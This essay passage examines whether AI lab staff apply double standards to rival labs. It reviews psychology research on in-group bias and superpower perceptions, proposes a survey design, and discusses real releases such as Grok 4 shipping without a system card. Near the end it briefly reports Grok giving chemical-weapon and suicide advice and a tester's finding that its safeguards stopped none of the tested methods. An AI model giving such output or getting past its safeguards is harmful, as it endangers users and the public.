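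| Staff condemn their rival | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The crossed test cannot distinguish the two rows because it uses only Alder's lead over Birch, which is 2 points in both. The uninvolved lab supplies the missing baseline. Tan's "saviour premium" also depends on the gap between the two labs' perceived safety, so overrating Alder or underrating Birch would add to the pressure to deploy first. The two errors need different remedies, because teaching Alder's staff to be humble about Alder would accomplish little if they already judged it accurately and were wrong only about Birch.

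If labs resemble political parties, their staff probably apply double standards mainly by exaggerating charges against rivals. An employee could therefore admit her own lab's faults freely and still be unfair to rivals.

### Love on one side, hate on the other

Altman made a claim about Anthropic's motives when he attributed its caution about Mythos to fear-based marketing. In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) asked people how far each side in a conflict acted out of love for its own members and how far out of hatred for its opponents.

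In the first study, 285 American Democrats and Republicans rated the motives of either their own party or the other one. Representative samples of 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza then rated the motives behind both sides' support for violence. The table gives the average ratings, and higher numbers mean stronger motives. The size of the American ratings can't be compared with that of the ratings in the other two rows.

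| Who answered | Own side's love | Own side's hate | Other side's love | Other side's hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American partisans | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

All three groups said their own side acted more from love than hate and the other side more from hate than love, though the Palestinians saw only a slight difference between the two motives on their own side. Waytz and colleagues suggest that expressing anger and hatred may be more normal for a less powerful group trying to change its situation.

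Israelis and Palestinians each rated both sides, so the formula for the crossed test applies to their answers. Subtracting hate from love gives one score for each side's motives. On that score, Israelis rated their own side 1.84 points above the Palestinians, while Palestinians rated the Israeli side 0.73 points below their own. Half the difference between 1.84 and −0.73 gives about 1.3 points of mutual favouritism, which is large given that every average in those two rows lies between 2.2 and 3.5.

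Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency in people's answers rather than an error. Unequal information may explain part of that tendency. Liane Young, who helped run the studies, points out in Boston College's *BC Psychologist Points to Motive Attribution as Prime Factor* that people see members of their own group caring for each other but see their rivals only when the conflict is heated. Lab staff likewise see their colleagues' care firsthand, but hear about a rival mainly when it launches a product or attacks one of theirs.

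In a survey of another 498 Israelis, those who attributed Palestinian violence more to hate than to love were less willing to negotiate (a correlation of −0.23) and less willing to vote for a peace deal (−0.15). These correlations are weak, and they don't show whether the view of motives caused the reluctance or followed from it.

Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, found the same pattern among 635 American partisans in 2018 and another 641 in 2019. They also found it among the 500 people in the 2019 group who gave usable answers again three months later. To measure how threatening each person found the other party, they used 24 statements such as "the other party holds too many positions of power and responsibility in this country".

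People who felt more threatened thought worse of the other party but no better of their own. In the 2018 sample, people who felt one standard deviation more threatened rated the other party's motives 1.17 points lower, again subtracting hate from love. They rated their own party's motives only 0.04 points lower, a difference indistinguishable from zero. In 2019, the other party's rating was 0.92 points lower and their own party's was 0.04 points higher. How strongly people identified with their party made no difference to this pattern.

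This fits the political half of Robertson and colleagues' replication, where members of the other party were also judged less favorably. But Hughes and Stewart measured how threatened people felt rather than manipulating it. People who already believe the other party is full of hatred will find it threatening, so the harsher view could cause the sense of threat or result from it. If threat does cause the harsher view, we would expect lab staff to judge a rival most severely when it has just overtaken them.

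### Rule-breaking by one's own party

Voters who punish their own party's candidate for breaking a rule they believe in may help the other party win. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to choose between invented candidates. They randomly varied the candidates' parties and policies, and gave some candidates positions that violate democratic principles, such as free elections and civil liberties.

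A candidate who took an undemocratic position lost about 11.7% of his vote share, but only 3.5% in contests with the combinations of party and policy that usually occur in real elections. Supporters of each party punished the other party's candidates more than their own for undemocratic behaviour, and the two parties' supporters did so about equally. Only about 13.1% of respondents would abandon their own party's candidate over a violation when that meant voting for the other party.

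The vast majority of respondents could tell which practices were undemocratic, so ignorance does not explain these results. The 13.1% figure also doesn't show that the others thought the violation acceptable, because a voter can condemn what her candidate did and still vote for him if she cares more about taxes or abortion. An engineer who stays at a lab after it breaks a promise may also judge the broken promise as harshly as she would a rival's. The unequal punishment is better evidence of a double standard. Graham and Svolik extended their statistical model to allow for a double standard and estimated a bias of 48.4% towards one's own party. They take this to mean that Americans are neither fully principled nor purely instrumental about democracy.

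Graham and Svolik also studied a real election, the 2017 congressional race in Montana, in which one of the two main candidates assaulted a journalist on the eve of the vote. Most voters had already sent in their ballots, so Graham and Svolik could compare them with the people who voted on the day. Voters turned against the candidate by crossing party lines only in politically moderate precincts, while those in heavily partisan precincts stayed loyal to their party.

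Simonovits, McCoy and Littvay (2022), in *Democratic Hypocrisy and Out-Group Threat*, measured approval more directly. They asked Americans about policies that erode democratic norms, in hypothetical situations where either the respondent's own party or the other party was in power. Respondents supported such policies more when their own party was in power. The effect was larger among people with a strong partisan identity and among those who felt threatened by the other party. Threat therefore went with more lenience towards rule-breaking by one's own side, whereas Hughes and Stewart found it related only to views of the other side. The results may differ because the studies asked different questions. Someone who fears the other party may want her own party to use every available means, even if she doesn't think its motives are any purer.

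Hypothetical answers might not carry over to real politics, so the same three researchers turned to surveys from 2006 to 2021, a period with two Republican and two Democratic presidents. *It's Not Just Trump* (Littvay, McCoy and Simonovits, 2024) examines whether people thought a president could ever be justified in shutting down Congress. About 11% thought so when the president belonged to the other party, and about 27% when he belonged to their own. The gap was 10 points when one party controlled the whole government, but about 27 points when control was divided and Congress could get in the president's way.

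Elections are roughly like swapping the names, because the office stays the same while the party holding it changes. The presidents also differ, and a voter might have good reasons to trust one with more power than another. But it is very unlikely that each party's supporters are right to extend that trust whenever their own party wins.

Littvay and colleagues asked 1,559 Americans in August 2020, under Trump, and 1,058 in December 2021, under Biden, about 16 ways of weakening democratic norms. Average support fell by 13.6 points among Republicans and rose by 10.6 among Democrats. However, Republicans became even more willing to accept candidates who reject election results, and Democrats were keener than Republicans on changing the size of the Supreme Court in both years. People were generally more permissive when their own party held the presidency, but most people in both surveys opposed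 every item except governing by executive order.

### When people are harder on their own side

Some psychologists have found the opposite pattern, in which people judge a misbehaving member of their own group more severely than an outsider who behaves the same way. José Marques and colleagues named it the black sheep effect in 1988. They argue that a bad member, unlike a bad outsider, damages the group's image and thus its members' self-image. On this account, severity too comes from loyalty, because condemning the offender lets the other members keep thinking well of the group.

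Many studies of the effect were very small, as Bonetto, Carsel and colleagues (2023) point out in *Group Membership and Deviance Punishment*, though textbooks often present the effect as well established. One study divided 37 people among four conditions, and another compared two groups totalling 28 people. Small studies that find an effect often exaggerate it.

Bonetto and colleagues ran six studies in France and the United States with 1,132 people. In three, Americans read about a brawl at the 2016 Olympics that either American or foreign fans had started. French participants judged people who expressed homophobic or dogmatic views and were either similar to them or different from them in age or nationality. Across the six studies, the difference in how participants judged in-group and out-group offenders was −0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.06.

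That result counts against the black sheep effect, but it counts equally against the view that people always favour their own side. American students gave almost the same rating to the behaviour of fans who started the fight whether those fans were American (−1.75 on a scale from −3 to 3) or Australian (−1.72). These experiments tested the idea in new ways rather than exactly repeating the early ones, and being 21 rather than 50, or French rather than Belgian, probably doesn't matter much to people. The description of the sports brawl also made clear who started it, which leaves less room for excuses than most disputes between companies do.

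The type of offence may also matter. In *Monitoring Moral Virtue*, Bettache, Hamamura and colleagues (2019) gave Dutch Muslims, American Christians and Indian Hindus invented stories about people who broke moral rules. Some offences hurt someone, and others were harmless but violated standards that hold a community together. People who identified strongly with their religious community judged the harmless offences more severely when a fellow member committed them, but they did not do this for harmful offences.

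People who identified strongly with their group favoured its members in Robertson and colleagues' trivial groups, but were severe towards them in these religious ones. An overestimator who chose selfishly broke no rule that defined the group. But a believer who ignores a religious rule threatens something the community shares, whereas an outsider may never have accepted the rule. People seem most likely to be severe towards their own side when the rule is central to what the group stands for, and harsh towards outsiders when the groups compete directly.

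A lab could meet both conditions. If Alder recruits people by promising never to release a model without outside testing and then breaks the promise, staff who joined for that reason might be angrier at Alder than at Birch, which never promised anything. They might still think worse of Birch on product quality or lobbying. Some may also see AI safety researchers at every lab as their in-group and their own employer's sales department as outsiders. A survey that records only the respondent's employer would miss this.

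### What has narrowed the gap

Valdesolo and DeSteno tested whether people are lenient with themselves instinctively or only after reasoning. In a 2008 experiment they again let people take the easy task, and 93% did so, according to Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Working to ignore our vice*. Some then rated their own fairness while memorising seven-digit strings, and others did so without distraction. Undistracted people rated their own choice as fairer than the same choice by someone else. Those memorising digits judged themselves as harshly as they judged others (Northeastern University, 2008).

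If leniency were automatic, memorising digits should have made no difference. Schwitzgebel, a philosopher, concludes that people first see their own act as they would see anyone's, and then have to work at excusing it. Memorising digits leaves them less capacity to do this. He adds that reflecting on past behaviour may therefore sometimes make people worse at judging it.

The kind of excuse also seems to matter. The article *Humanizing the Transgressor and Lightening the Immoral Behavior* found that readers were more lenient when a likeable person denied responsibility for an act than when he defended the act as harmless.

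The worse-rival argument is an excuse of this type when a lab uses it to claim that competition left it no choice. However, *Humanizing the Transgressor and Lightening the Immoral Behavior* is about individuals, not companies.

Mental load does not always reduce the double standard. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion*, asked 150 Chinese students how acceptable various misdeeds were when they or other people committed them. The control group rated their own misdeeds 0.50 points more acceptable than other people's. In a second group, who had to memorise complicated strings of letters and numbers, the gap was only 0.03. But it was 1.01 in a third group, who had first done a tiring exercise in which they named the colour a word was printed in while ignoring the colour the word named. In a follow-up study, students in a bad mood showed a larger gap under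 either treatment.

The exhausted and the distracted students differed by about three standard deviations, which is unusually large for psychology, so the result needs repeating. Both this study and the 2008 experiment compared people's judgements of themselves and of others, not of two groups. Having a safety committee memorise digits during a meeting would also be impractical. The experiments are more useful for showing that careful thought doesn't prevent double standards if people use it to justify their own conduct.

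In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty research on whether it deters crime. People in such experiments usually find fault with studies that contradict their views and accept those that support them. Asking participants to be fair and unbiased made little difference, but asking whether they would have judged a study the same way had it reached the opposite conclusion largely removed the bias. A lab could similarly ask staff, before they criticise a rival's release, what they would say about the same tests and safeguards if their own lab had published them.

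In 2018, Emile Bruneau and colleagues reported that Americans became less inclined to blame Muslims collectively for terrorism after being led to notice that they did not hold themselves responsible for violence by members of their own group. A study in Spain, published in 2020, found that the effect was still present a year later. Participants compared two of their own judgements, and the researchers did not have to tell them which one was wrong.

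The same exercise could make lab staff fairer to rivals, but it could also lead them to excuse both sides. Someone who notices that she forgave Alder for rushing its tests can become consistent by forgiving Birch as well. That would remove the double standard without improving the testing. The order of the cases may matter too, since Uhlmann and colleagues' students kept their verdict on the first trolley story when they judged the second.

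In the fifth study by Waytz and colleagues, 331 Democrats and Republicans rated their own party's motives and then the other party's, and a random half could earn money for rating the other party accurately. Those not offered money thought the other party acted more from hate (5.27) than from love (3.89), while those offered money rated its love (4.70) above its hate (4.35). The group offered money was also somewhat more optimistic that the parties could resolve their differences.

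So the partisans could give a more generous answer when they were offered money. The money may have made them think harder or stop giving the answer that felt loyal. They may also have given the answer they guessed the researchers would reward, without quite believing it, although the rise in optimism suggests that at least some of the change was sincere.

### From students and partisans to lab staff

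The people in these experiments were mostly students, online volunteers and ordinary voters. None asked employees to judge the same technical decision when made by their own company and by a competitor. Expertise might make such employees fairer, because an engineer who can recognize a thorough test has less need to rely on the lab's name. But it might also help her excuse her own company, because she can find more differences between two releases than a layperson can. Valdesolo and DeSteno's 2008 result is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

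Financial incentives probably affect lab staff differently from the partisans in the study by Waytz and colleagues, who earned more if they judged their opponents accurately. An employee with shares gains when her lab does well, whether or not she is right about its rivals, and she may gain from persuading customers that a rival is careless. She has some interest in accuracy, since a lab that misjudges its competitors can make expensive mistakes, but that reward is distant and shared with everyone else at the company.

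Lab staff also chose their group, whereas Robertson and colleagues could label people overestimators at random. An engineer who joined Alder because she already thought it more careful than Birch would rate it higher even if working there had not changed her standards.

Researchers could survey engineers who change employers, since they cannot assign engineers to labs at random. If an engineer moves from Birch to Alder and then judges Birch's old releases more harshly than she did while working there, her original preferences can't fully explain the change. She might have learned something at Alder that justifies it, or she might have left Birch on bad terms. Asking her to rate descriptions of releases with the labs' names swapped, both before and after the move, would help separate these explanations.

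## Surveys of superpowers and professions judging themselves and others

In a 1965 study, the American psychologist Stuart Oskamp reported that American university students applied a double standard to similar or identical actions by the United States and the Soviet Union. Researchers can't randomly assign people to countries or engineers to labs, but Oskamp kept the action the same, or nearly so, and varied the country. His study is the closest precedent for a survey of rival labs, because the two competitors had done comparable things.

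In *A factor-analytic study of the double standard in attitudes*, Oskamp and Hartry (1968) asked 320 first-year college students to rate 50 actions that the United States and the Soviet Union had both recently taken. The students almost always rated the American actions favourably and usually rated the Soviet ones unfavourably. The gap was widest for warlike and competitive actions, fairly small for conciliatory ones and almost absent for the free spread of information.

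A general liking for the United States should have raised the scores of all its actions by about the same amount. The students may instead have used the country's name to guess the purpose of an ambiguous act. A larger military budget can serve defence or conquest, whereas sharing information looks much the same whoever does it. Students may also have rated both versions of a friendly act near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for a difference between them.

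Oskamp and Hartry also used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds items people tend to rate alike. Hostile actions formed the main cluster for both countries, but the three smaller clusters hardly overlapped between the two. This suggests that the students judged the two countries by partly different criteria, which a difference in average ratings can't show. Small clusters are often unstable, though, so this is weak evidence.

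When students received information on both sides, their attitudes became more neutral. They thought less well of American warlike actions and of American disapproval of other nations. They became more consistent partly by judging their own country more strictly, not just by excusing its rival.

### Bias or a real difference

The American students could have been right. They knew the Soviet Union was a dictatorship that had crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956, so they could reasonably have thought a Soviet arms increase more dangerous than an American one. Two acts described in the same words can differ in purpose and likely results. To apply the crossed test, Oskamp would have needed Soviet students to rate the same list.

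According to *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), the social psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who spoke conversational Russian, visited the Soviet Union and reported in 1961 that Russians had a distorted picture of Americans that was curiously similar to the American picture of them. He called this a "mirror image". His evidence was informal, based on one visitor's impressions, and Soviet citizens had good reason to be careful about what they told an American.

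Abbe finds that the United States and China now describe each other as expansionist and escalatory, but that Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China. She adds that American views may be becoming as negative.

Researchers have also surveyed people in a third country. In *U.S. and Canadian Attitudes Toward International Interactions*, Eagles and Tobin (1992) gave American and French-Canadian students some of Oskamp's original statements and some newer ones. Both groups showed a double standard, but it was stronger among the Americans. Gender, education and party affiliation generally made no significant difference.

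Outside judges can help separate bias from a real difference. In an invented example, the American students rate the United States 3 points above the Soviet Union for the same acts, and the Canadians rate it 2 points above. If the Canadians are impartial and know the same facts, 2 points reflect a real difference and 1 point is American favouritism. But Canada was an American ally, so the Canadians may favour the United States too. If their whole 2-point gap is bias, the American bias is 3 points. The American bias is therefore at least 1 point, as long as the Canadians aren't biased against the United States.

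This reasoning also applies to AI labs. Some university researchers who could serve as outside judges have worked for a lab or accepted its money, so high ratings from them wouldn't prove that the lab's own staff are unbiased.

### When each side expects the worst of the other

Oskamp's questionnaire covered actions the two countries had already taken. In an arms race, each side also has to guess what the other wants. Game theorists often described the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country is better off arming whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both disarmed.

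In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) surveyed US senators and people standing in for the Soviet political elite, and reviewed political declarations from both countries. Each side seemed to want mutual disarmament most, but to believe that the other most wanted to arm alone, a situation Plous called a "perceptual dilemma".

| | Prisoner's dilemma: what each side wants | Perceptual dilemma: what each side wants | Perceptual dilemma: what each side thinks the other wants |
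|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Arm alone | Both disarm | Arm alone |
| Second | Both disarm | Arm alone | Both disarm |
| Third | Both arm | Both arm | Both arm |
| Worst | Disarm alone | Disarm alone | Disarm alone |

The survey result covers only the top row of the perceptual dilemma. The rest is filled in by assuming that each country would rather be ahead than level in an arms race and most fears disarming alone.

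A country that most wants mutual disarmament will disarm if it expects its rival to disarm too. But it thinks its rival would rather be the only one armed, so it expects the rival to arm in any case and arms as well. The rival reasons the same way, and both end up with their third choice. To an outsider, their behaviour looks the same as in a prisoner's dilemma, and each country takes the other's weapons as proof that it was right about what the other wanted.

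*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a similar problem, which it calls a "trust dilemma", among countries racing to build superintelligent AI. It argues that such a race risks war between great powers, loss of control over the AI and a dangerous concentration of power, so rational, well-informed countries would prefer mutual restraint. Plous's findings suggest that countries might keep racing even if they understood these dangers, because each could be wrong about its rival.

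The main weakness of Plous's survey is that it used stand-ins for Soviet leaders. A perceptual dilemma exists only if the senators were wrong about what Soviet leaders wanted, and the stand-ins' answers can't establish that. If the real leaders did want to arm alone, the senators had judged them correctly. The official declarations don't settle the matter either, because a government planning to arm alone would also say it wanted peace.

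The senators' account of their own side also needs checking. Group-serving attribution would lead people to say that their country wants peace and its rival wants an advantage, whether or not that is true. Plous thought that neither side's perceptions matched the true payoffs.

Two years later, in a second paper titled *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1987) tested whether the distinction matters in practice. Participants played either a prisoner's dilemma or a perceptual dilemma against one of two strategies. People kept competing in both games when the strategy simply matched their behaviour. A strategy that cooperated unconditionally before it began matching drew significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma.

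In a perceptual dilemma, cooperating first can correct a mistaken belief about what the other side wants. In a prisoner's dilemma there is no such mistake, so cooperating first only lets the other player take advantage. If two labs are in a perceptual dilemma, one might persuade the other to slow down by holding back a model, but only if the rival believes the restraint is sincere. When Anthropic withheld Mythos, Altman seemed to doubt its sincerity and talked about fear-based marketing.

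Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of an offer because an opponent made it. In three large experiments published in 2022, the political scientist Kertzer and three colleagues tested this and other biases that can make foreign policy more aggressive. They found that groups were as biased as individuals, and that diverse groups did about as well as more uniform ones. A lab may therefore not judge a rival's offer any more fairly by discussing it in a committee.

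### Asking both sides

More recently, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek ran a survey experiment in China and the United States for *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024). They found signs in both countries of a security dilemma, in which each country acts for its own defence without realising how threatening it looks to the other. The signs were stronger among the Chinese respondents.

In this experiment, taking the other country's perspective changed people's policy preferences, but often toward escalation rather than cooperation. If people already consider a rival hostile, imagining its plans may only make the threat more vivid. Abbe therefore recommends "perspective seeking", which means looking for evidence about the rival and revising one's beliefs accordingly.

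An Alder engineer who wonders why Birch shortened its safety tests should therefore try to ask someone at Birch. If she guesses, she may settle on the motive she already suspected. Birch's staff might not tell her the truth, but she can check their answer against other evidence.

In a 2026 study, Kertzer and four colleagues measured how accurately American foreign policy elites understood public opinion by comparing the beliefs of 4,852 elites with answers from 13,687 members of the public. The elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was, mainly because they relied on stereotypes. Plous would have needed a similar comparison with real Soviet leaders to show that the senators were mistaken.

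### Researchers and doctors

Professionals are more like lab staff than citizens of rival countries are, because they chose their field and have expert knowledge of the conduct they are judging. Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög (2024), in *Bounded research ethicality*, surveyed researchers and doctoral students at Sweden's state-funded universities and colleges. Sweden's statistics agency invited all 33,290 of them, and 11,050 answered.

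The researchers first read eight rules of good research practice, including reporting methods openly, declaring commercial interests and judging other people's research fairly. They then rated how much they followed good practice compared with others in their field, and how much their field did compared with other fields. The scale ran from 1 (much less) to 7 (much more), with 4 meaning no difference.

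| Comparison | Better | The same | Worse | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oneself and others in the field | 44% | 55% | Under 1% | 4.65 |
| Own field and other fields | 29% | 63% | 8% | 4.31 |

The 44% who rated themselves better are notable only because hardly anyone rated themselves worse, since nearly half of any group can be better than its median member. Some respondents may have been comparing themselves with an average pulled down by a few fraudsters, in which case most researchers really could be slightly better than average. Lindkvist and colleagues also point out that people with a low opinion of their own practice may have been less likely to answer.

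The comparison between fields is more relevant to labs, and Lindkvist and colleagues think non-response is less likely to have distorted it. Researchers in each of four fields (the humanities and the natural, medical and social sciences) rated their own field above others on average. They can't all be right by the same standard, but they may have had different rules in mind, just as two labs may disagree about what "safest" means.

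The favouritism was modest. Most researchers saw no difference between their field and others, and the average advantage they gave their field was about half the advantage they gave themselves. When Lindkvist and colleagues divided the fields into 38 smaller ones, researchers in all 38 rated their own field higher on average, but the estimates for 16 were too uncertain to rule out a difference of zero.

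People who rated themselves highly were only slightly more likely to rate their field highly (a correlation of 0.14), so loyalty to a field doesn't seem to come only from self-regard. For labs, this is a reason to separate an engineer's opinion of a release she worked on from her opinion of her employer's other releases.

The wording of the questions may have exaggerated the gaps. Lindkvist and colleagues note that people usually favour themselves more when they compare themselves with others on a single scale than when they rate each side separately, and more when the question is about a virtue than about a fault. Oskamp's method collects ratings of specific acts, many of them hostile, so it is probably a tougher test of bias than asking lab staff which company is more responsible.

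Doctors have been similarly confident that they can resist outside pressure. Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee (2001), in *Of principles and pens*, surveyed 117 first- and second-year internal medicine residents about gifts and promotions from drug companies, and 105 answered. The residents trained at the University of California, San Francisco, and worked in four hospitals, according to the consumer group Public Citizen (2001).

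Of the trainees who answered, 61% said that promotions and contact with the industry did not influence what they prescribed, but only 16% thought the same was true of other doctors. Unless these trainees were unusually hard to influence, many of them must have been wrong about themselves or too cynical about other doctors. The survey can't show which, because it did not examine their prescriptions.

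The trainees did not always follow their own principles either. Thirteen considered free conference lunches inappropriate and 18 objected to free pens, but all of them had accepted the gift they objected to. Even so, more than two thirds of the trainees thought it appropriate for a hospital or medical school to have rules about contact with the industry.

Lab staff face commercial pressure too, and they might also think it affects everyone else's judgement more than their own. They could still support industry-wide rules, if only because they think their rivals need them. But the trainees compared themselves with other doctors, not their own hospital with a competitor. So an engineer might think herself immune to commercial pressure and still consider her employer as susceptible as any other lab.

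### An Oskamp questionnaire for AI labs

A similar questionnaire for Alder and Birch would list actions that both labs had taken. It should include several kinds of action, since Oskamp and Hartry's students were much more one-sided about some kinds than others.

| Kind of action | Gap among students in 1968 | Possible item for lab staff |
|---|---|---|
| Warlike or competitive | Largest | The lab bought enough computing power to train a much larger model |
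| Conciliatory | Relatively small | The lab delayed a release so that outsiders could test the model |
| Free spread of information | Almost absent | The lab published research on its own model's failures |

If labs are like superpowers in this respect, their staff will disagree most about scaling and lobbying, and hardly at all about published safety research. A survey could then miss the double standard if it asked only about research papers, or exaggerate how widely it applies if it asked only about computing power.

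Each employee should see half the actions under Alder's name and the other half under Birch's, with the names swapped for other employees. Staff at both labs should take part, and some items should name an uninvolved lab.

The questionnaire could also borrow from Plous. Employees would rank four outcomes: both labs slow down, only Alder does, only Birch does, or neither does. They would then guess how the other lab's staff had ranked them. If both staffs put a mutual slowdown first but each expected the other to want to press ahead alone, the result would look like a perceptual dilemma, this time based on answers from both sides rather than from stand-ins.

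If lab staff favoured their employer as strongly as the Swedish researchers favoured their field (by 0.35 standard deviations), such a survey would need only about 65 respondents at a lab to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias. Getting a representative sample would be harder. Only a third of the Swedish researchers answered a survey sent by a government agency, and lab staff might worry that their employer would identify them. If mostly loyal or mostly disgruntled employees replied, the results would be poor evidence of what other staff think.

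Employees' answers might also differ from those of the executives who make the decisions. In a 2022 analysis of 162 paired comparisons, Kertzer found that political scientists had overstated how differently elites and the general public make decisions. This is some reason to think surveys of employees could tell us about executives, although chief executives don't differ from engineers in the same ways that senators differ from voters.

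The analogy with superpowers is weakest where lab staff know more than Oskamp's students did. Most of the students knew little about either country's military budget beyond what they had read in the news. An engineer may know that her own lab delayed a release for a month of serious testing, while a rival delayed one because it was short of chips. If she rates the two delays differently, she may be responding to facts the questionnaire leaves out. Using invented releases, described in detail, would reduce this problem, but the survey would no longer cover the real decisions that the labs argue about.

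People also move between AI labs more easily than they moved between the superpowers. Probably few of Oskamp's students had friends in Moscow or expected to work there, whereas an AI engineer may have former colleagues at a rival lab and apply for a job there next year. This could make her judge the rival more fairly, or more harshly if she used to work there and left after a dispute.

Finally, two superpowers dominated the nuclear arms race, but at least five labs compete at the frontier of AI. Even if Alder and Birch discovered that both wanted to slow down, they might keep going because they expected a third lab to overtake them. Both labs also sell products that people find useful, so either could prefer continued development to a mutual slowdown without misjudging the other.

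## How labs have judged each other's model releases

No one has run such a survey at the labs, so the evidence has to come from what people at the labs have said publicly about real releases. These comments are easiest to use when two labs did comparable things and someone at one of them commented on both. Few cases have both comments, and in some the only comment on a lab's own conduct is a company announcement.

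### ChatGPT and the first Claude

The rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic goes back to their opposite decisions about whether to release a chatbot. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 but did not release it to the public. OpenAI was working on a similar assistant and considered launching it with GPT-4 in March 2023, according to a June 2026 Reuters article carried by Daily Sabah. In mid-November 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, heard rumours of Anthropic's project and told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. "We got to ship this in two weeks", one person recalled. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30.

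Anthropic and OpenAI each described their own choice as the responsible one. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), Anthropic said it had put safety research with Claude ahead of a public launch, and had begun releasing the model once the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research release and a step in its "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems early and improving them with experience.

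These explanations may be honest but incomplete. A belief in iterative deployment explains why OpenAI would release a chatbot, but not why it needed one within two weeks. Anthropic may also have had practical reasons to wait, since it was a young company with far fewer users and less money than OpenAI. Reuters' account is weakened by its reliance on anonymous sources recalling events from more than three years earlier, and it was published while both companies were preparing to sell shares.

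If Reuters is right, Altman hurried because of an Anthropic chatbot, perhaps without knowing that Anthropic had been holding it back. The superpowers in Plous's work could at least count each other's missiles. When a lab quietly withholds a model, its rivals see no sign of restraint and may hear only that the model exists.

Neither company judged the other in its explanation, so the case shows only how each judged its own decision. The two labs started from different criteria. Anthropic worried about speeding up the development of AI, and OpenAI wanted the public to use AI early so that the public and the technology could both adapt. An employee who sincerely held either view could disapprove of the other lab's choice without applying a double standard.

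### Missing and late system cards

In 2025 Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a model without a system card.

| Model | Released | First system card | Explanation from the lab's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | April 16 | The release was "experimental" |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | None | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | August | An adviser said xAI had tested it |

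Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free to anyone without publishing anything about its safety. Nine days later, the head of product for Gemini explained this by calling the release "experimental", according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. PauseAI campaigns against the labs, but Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, also found that Google appeared to have broken promises it had made to the US government and at international summits.

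Twenty-two days after releasing the model, Google published its six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in which it promised a report on dangerous capabilities "soon". A Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*. In August, critics in the British parliament were still complaining that the card lacked substantive detail about outside tests. Google DeepMind replied that it stood by its testing and reporting, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

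OpenAI had a better excuse for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card. In July 2023 several leading labs promised the White House to publish reports on major releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. GPT-4.1 arguably fell outside that promise, since OpenAI released a stronger model, o3, two days later and published a system card for it. Google couldn't make that argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many people considered the best model available.

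xAI released Grok 4 the day after an earlier version of its chatbot had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company did not answer questions about whether a system card existed, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported. It hadn't published one for any earlier Grok either.

Two safety researchers at rival labs publicly criticized xAI over Grok. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". He complained that xAI had released no system card or information about dangerous-capability tests, and that Grok offered advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of documentation "reckless" and said it broke with best practice at other major labs. Al-Sibai describes both men's posts in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon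 Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*.

Barak acknowledged that he worked at a competitor and had been reluctant to post, but insisted that "it's not about competition". The rest of his post partly supports this. He named four of OpenAI's competitors, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese lab DeepSeek, as companies that publish such cards. He also said Grok's companion mode amplifies the worst problems "we currently have" with emotional dependence, which seems to count OpenAI among the labs with a problem.

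Marks conceded that Google and OpenAI "have issues" with their releases, and according to other reports of the same post, he included Anthropic. He considered xAI worse because the other labs at least did something to assess safety before a release and documented the results. He would have had no reason to defend Google and OpenAI if he had only wanted to criticize competitors.

Some rivals may still be more disliked than others. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, and many safety researchers know colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind better than they know anyone at xAI. If there was a double standard, the older labs might have judged xAI more harshly than they judged each other, rather than each lab favoring only itself.

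### Is a late card as bad as no card?

Grok 4 had been out for about a week and had no card when Marks and Barak criticised it. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had no card about a week after its release. Both companies eventually published one, xAI about six weeks late and Google about three. xAI also published a risk management policy, which AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticised severely. By the following April, xAI was publishing results on malicious use and loss of control, as in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

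There were still good reasons to judge xAI more severely in July. Its record gave outsiders little reason to expect a card at all, and Grok's behaviour suggested that the card might be missing because xAI had not done the safety work it would have described. An anonymous user tested Grok 4 on July 10 and 11 and described the results in *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025). By July 15 xAI had added simple keyword filters, but the tester said they stopped none of the methods in the post.

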